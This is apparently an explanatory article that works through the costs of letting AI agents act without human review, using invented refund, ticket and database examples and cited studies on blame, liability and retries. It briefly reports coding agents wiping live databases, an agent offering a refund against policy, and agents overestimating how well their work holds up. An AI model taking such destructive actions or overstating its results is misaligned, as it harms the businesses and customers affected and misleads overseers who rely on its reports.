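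The difference can be far larger in other work. Suppose a lender loses $200 when its agent wrongly refuses a loan, but the total loss, mostly to the applicant, is $20,000. With the same review costs, the lender would drop its reviewers once the agent was right 96.5% of the time, but counting everyone's losses would raise that threshold to 99.97%. If the agent were right 98% of the time, dropping review would save the lender $2.12 per application and cost applicants about $317 on average.

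Outsiders do bear some of these losses, as the Medicare breach and the flaw in Lovable's apps showed. But these cases don't show that a firm reviewed less because others would bear the loss. To show that, researchers would have to compare how much firms review when they bear different shares of the same kind of loss. For now, the argument that thresholds are too low rests mainly on theory. The same problem can arise inside a firm. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), workers delegate too much because they save effort while their employer bears the losses from errors.

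### When a manager's threshold is too high

A manager may have the opposite problem if her bosses blame her for an agent's mistakes but not for slow or expensive human work. If she would pay $300 to avoid the blame for one wrong refund, she will treat a $200 failure as if it cost $500, and want a success rate of 98.7% before she drops review. If her bosses also overlook the cost of review, and she counts only $1 of the $5 each review costs, she will want 99.7%. In both cases, she would keep reviewing an agent that succeeds 98% of the time, which wastes $2.12 a refund.

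In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to imagine that a two-member bank team had made a mistake with a loan, without saying which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human.

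People also avoid AI when it might make them look bad. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with advice from an AI, and told them that an evaluator would help choose who got better-paid work. They switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when the evaluator could see only their accuracy, but 26.2% of the time when the evaluator could also see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Their fear was reasonable, because when some of the freelancers later rated each other, they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

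Neither study tested managers deciding whether to let an agent work alone or measured how much blame people get for slow work. A firm can reduce the risk by recording the clerk's mistakes and the cost of review in the same accounts as the agent's failures, and judging the manager on the total.

### How liability moves the threshold

Liability makes the firm pay for losses it would otherwise ignore, which raises a threshold that is too low. If the refund shop had to compensate every customer for the $40, its threshold would rise from 95.5% to 96.5%. But many customers won't notice the error or bother to claim. If one in four received compensation, the threshold would rise only to 95.8%, and the shop would have to pay $160 per successful claim to bring it up to 96.5%. Larger penalties would make the shop review too much.

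Courts have not yet settled who should pay when an autonomous agent causes harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two ways legal scholars have proposed to hold developers liable. Product liability would apply if a defective design caused the harm, and unjust enrichment would let a court take away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense.

Darapaneni and colleagues draw on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, which recommends placing liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Often several parties could each reduce it, and any party that bears none of the loss will do too little. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that current rules handle this badly. The person who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

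Contracts can create the same problem. If the agent's supplier agrees to cover $150 of every $200 failure, the shop bears only $50, and its review threshold falls to 79.2%. Each failure still costs $200 in total, but the shop has less reason to look for it. The supplier should therefore require the shop to keep reviewing refunds until the agent's success rate passes 96.5%.

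## Run the full calculation on three jobs

Suppose the online shop is considering agents for three jobs: sorting support tickets, issuing refunds and changing its live database. The inputs below are invented. These refunds are smaller and quicker than the ones priced earlier, so the costs are lower. For the success rates, we assume that steps fail independently and that one uncorrected mistake makes the task fail. The last column shows the database job again after the shop has set up and tested a way to restore the database.

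| | Tickets | Refunds | Database | Database with restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Step reliability | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Success rate, *p* | 95.1% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Agent's running cost, *a* | $0.05 | $0.30 | $20 | $20 |
| Person's cost, *h* | $2 | $6 | $800 | $800 |
| Person's error rate, *q* | 3% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Review cost, *r* | $0.50 | $1.50 | $150 | $150 |
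| Catch rate, *d* | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fix cost, *f* | $1 | $4 | $300 | $300 |
| Failure cost, *L* | $4 | $60 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| **Cost, agent alone** | $0.25 | $6.02 | $4,780 | $210 |
| **Cost, agent with review** | $0.63 | $3.25 | $1,145 | $231 |
| **Cost, person** | $2.12 | $7.20 | $1,050 | $810 |
| Success rate needed to work alone | 79.2% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 89.0% |
| Step reliability needed to work alone | 95.4% | 99.83% | 99.996% | 99.88% |
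| **Cheapest choice** | Agent alone | Agent with review | Person | Agent alone |

The refund agent and the database agent have the same success rate, but the shop should review the refund agent and not use the database agent until it has a working restore.

### Tickets

The sorting agent's mistakes cost an average of 20 cents a ticket, and a check costs 50 cents. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would save only 15 cents a ticket. The 50-cent figure is realistic. *TickIt* (2025), which describes an AI system for escalating support tickets, estimates that an analyst needs about a minute to read a ticket's messages and decide whether to escalate it, which costs 50 cents at $30 an hour.

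The 95.1% success rate is easier to doubt. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested AI systems on a public collection of 47,837 tickets in eight categories. The best of four small or older language models, given the category names and three examples of each, sorted 47.7% correctly. A much smaller model trained on 33,486 of the tickets got 87.9% right. With the costs in the table, the trained model could work alone at 53 cents a ticket. The language model would need review, because it would cost $1.39 a ticket with review and $2.14 without.

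The comparison was uneven because the language models were not given definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project". A shop could write those definitions, and a newer model would probably do better, but the shop should measure the success rate on its own tickets before assuming 95%.

The $4 failure cost assumes that whoever receives a misdirected ticket simply passes it on. Gupta cites an industry average of $17.19 for an IT service desk to handle one ticket by phone. If every misdirected ticket led to another call at that price, review would be cheaper, at 76 cents a ticket compared with 89 cents without it.

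### Refunds

The refund agent working alone costs less than the clerk, and having her review its work nearly halves that cost. With review, the shop spends less than half of what the clerk alone would cost, and 1.9% of refunds go out wrong, about the same as her 2%.

The success rate depends on what counts as a correct refund. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automatic checks on agents' work, sets eight requirements for a retail refund agent. They include verifying the customer before acting on the order, refunding exactly the authorized amount, and telling the customer only what the records support. An agent can refund the right amount and still violate another requirement.

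Such lapses can be common. In their test on patients' records, Chatrath and colleagues found that success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points when they also counted serious procedural defects as failures. A 13.1-point drop would lower the refund agent's success rate to 77.4%. Review would still be the cheapest choice, at $5.24 a refund.

Some failures will also cost far more than $60. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives a simulated example in which an agent offers to refund $989.70 for a tablet to a customer's credit card, although the shop's policy requires refunding the gift card used to buy it. A software check stops the payment. The shop owed the customer a refund, so this mistake might not have cost it the full amount. But even if one failure in 20 cost $989.70 and the rest cost $60, review would still be cheapest, at $4.14 a refund.

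### The database

Without a restore, the agent with review costs $95 more per change than the engineer. It saves $630 in labor on each change, but 1.9% of its changes go wrong unnoticed, compared with 0.5% of the engineer's. At $50,000 each, the additional failures cost $702 a change, and fixing the mistakes that the reviewer catches adds $23.

The restore lowers the failure cost for everyone, but it helps the agent most because the agent fails most often. The cost of the cheapest option falls from $1,050 to $210 per change, so the restore is worth up to $840 per change, or $42,000 a year if the shop makes 50 changes.

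Two real deletions show how much recovery can differ. Fortune (2026) describes a coding agent that erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live database, including years of course data. He got the data back with help from AWS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the newest usable backup at PocketOS, the car rental software company, was three months old, and that its founder spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

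The $2,000 figure assumes the restore always works. If a failed restore means a $50,000 loss, the agent should work alone only if the restore fails less than about once in 180 attempts. To be 95% confident of that, the shop would need about 530 successful test restores in a row, which few shops will run.

A cautious shop might therefore keep the reviewer, because she adds only about $21 to the cost of a change if the restore never fails and saves $345 if it fails one time in ten.

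### Which decisions flip

The next table shows how far one input has to move, with the others unchanged, before a different choice becomes cheapest:

| Job and current choice | Failure cost | Catch rate | Step reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets: agent alone | Above $13.75: review | No change at any rate | Below 95.4%: review |
| Refunds: agent with review | Below $23.66: agent alone | Below 28%: agent alone | Above 99.83%: agent alone; below 97.8%: clerk |
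| Database: engineer | Below $43,200: review | Above 82%: review | Above 99.91%: review |
| Database with restore: agent alone | Above $2,270: review | Above 93%: review | Below 99.88%: review |

Halving or doubling the failure cost changes the decision for the database, but not for tickets or refunds. Without a restore, halving the failure cost makes the reviewed agent cheaper than the engineer. With a restore, doubling the failure cost makes review worthwhile.

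The database decision without a restore is too close to settle by measurement. A catch rate of 82% instead of 80% would reverse it, as would one bad step in 1,120 instead of one in 1,000. The shop would need about 1,500 planted errors to measure the catch rate to within two percentage points. But the reviewed agent would cause a $50,000 failure almost four times as often as the engineer, so a shop that couldn't easily absorb that loss should choose the engineer, even if the averages were equal.

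Changing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. The sorting agent can work alone if its step reliability is 97% or if a failure costs $8. If both are true, review is cheaper, at 89 cents a ticket compared with $1.18 alone. The refund decision holds even when two inputs change together. If the agent made twice as many mistakes per step and the reviewer caught only 60% of failures, review would still be cheapest, at $6.61.

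Gupta varied the costs in a similar way on real ticket data, using a simple trained classifier that could sort a ticket itself or pass it to a person. For 15 of the 16 combinations of costs, the best choice on past tickets was a confidence cut-off, which ranged from 22% to 88%. On new tickets, the chosen rule cost less than both full automation and full manual sorting in 14 of the 16. The classifier and the tickets were the same throughout, so a cut-off copied from another company could be badly wrong even if the software were identical.

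### Four mistakes that look like good news

Each of these mistakes makes the agent look cheaper than it is, and nothing in the arithmetic would alert the shop:

| Mistake | Choice it leads to | Expected cost | Actual cost | Cost of a better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a 97% benchmark score as the refund agent's success rate | Agent alone | $2.10 | $6.02 | $3.25 |
| Leaving $40 of cleanup out of the $60 refund failure cost | Agent alone | $2.21 | $6.02 | $3.25 |
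| Assuming that review catches every database failure | Agent with review | $199 | $1,145 | $1,050 |
| Treating three tries at a refund as independent | Agent alone, with retries | $0.38 | about $4.90 | about $0.90 |

**Using a benchmark score as the success rate.** The 6.5-point gap in the table is small compared with some real gaps. When software maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes for METR (2026), the share they would accept averaged 24 points below the share that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, as they accepted only 68% of human fixes that the projects had already adopted. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now.

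A score can be misleading even when the benchmark resembles the job. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, three leading models scored 64 on the cases they could see while working and 48 on hidden ones. Agents predicted a gap of only 5.5 points on average, so an agent's own estimate of how well its work will hold up can't replace testing it on new cases.

**Leaving out cleanup.** The shop can easily overlook cleanup if it takes its failure cost from the payment log, which records overpayments but not the hours spent finding and correcting them. At $20 a failure, the agent appears to need no review. Adding the missing $40 for cleanup nearly triples the cost of letting it work alone.

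**Assuming that review catches everything.** With a perfect reviewer, the database agent would cost $199 a change and easily beat the engineer. One way to avoid this mistake is to give reviewed work an error rate of its own, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) does. If a share *e* of results is still wrong after review, and the fix cost is small enough to ignore, review is worthwhile only when

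*p* < 1 − *e* − *r*/*L*

This error rate can include correct results that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. For the refund job, review would cost more than it saved if she did this to more than about 5% of the agent's correct refunds.

**Treating retries as independent.** Suppose a program recognizes every wrong refund and gives the agent up to three tries. If the tries were independent, the agent would fail all three on fewer than one refund in 1,000. The shop might decide that so few failures weren't worth sending to the clerk, and issue the third refund even if it was wrong.

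*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) shows how wrong that estimate can be. One coding agent solved 76.1% of problems on the first try and 81.2% within three, when independent tries would have solved 98.6%. The paper attributes the shortfall to failed attempts that stay in the agent's working record and mislead it. But we can't tell from two success rates whether that is the cause or some problems were just too hard for the agent. Another agent, which started afresh on each try, solved 33.2% with one try and 49.5% within five, when independent tries would have solved 86.7%.

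Hard tasks account for a lot of failures in *Bank-World* (2026), where agents attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one setting, Claude Opus completed six tasks every time and eight tasks never, so eight tries solved at most 17 of the 25, or 68%. Its average success rate per try was therefore at least 29.5%. If every try had succeeded independently at even that minimum rate, eight tries would have solved about 94% of the tasks.

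The error always runs in this direction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that if tries share conditions such as the difficulty of the task, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be higher than independence predicts. For a rough correction, *UpSkill* (2026) gives the number of independent tries that *k* correlated ones are worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their results. At a correlation of 0.5, three tries are worth one and a half.

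If retries fixed failed refunds at the same rate as they did for the first coding agent, 7.5% of refunds would still be wrong after three tries. Letting those go out would bring the average cost to about $4.90 a refund. If the clerk did them instead, the average would be about $0.90, but she would have to do 75 of every 1,000 refunds, rather than the one the shop had expected.
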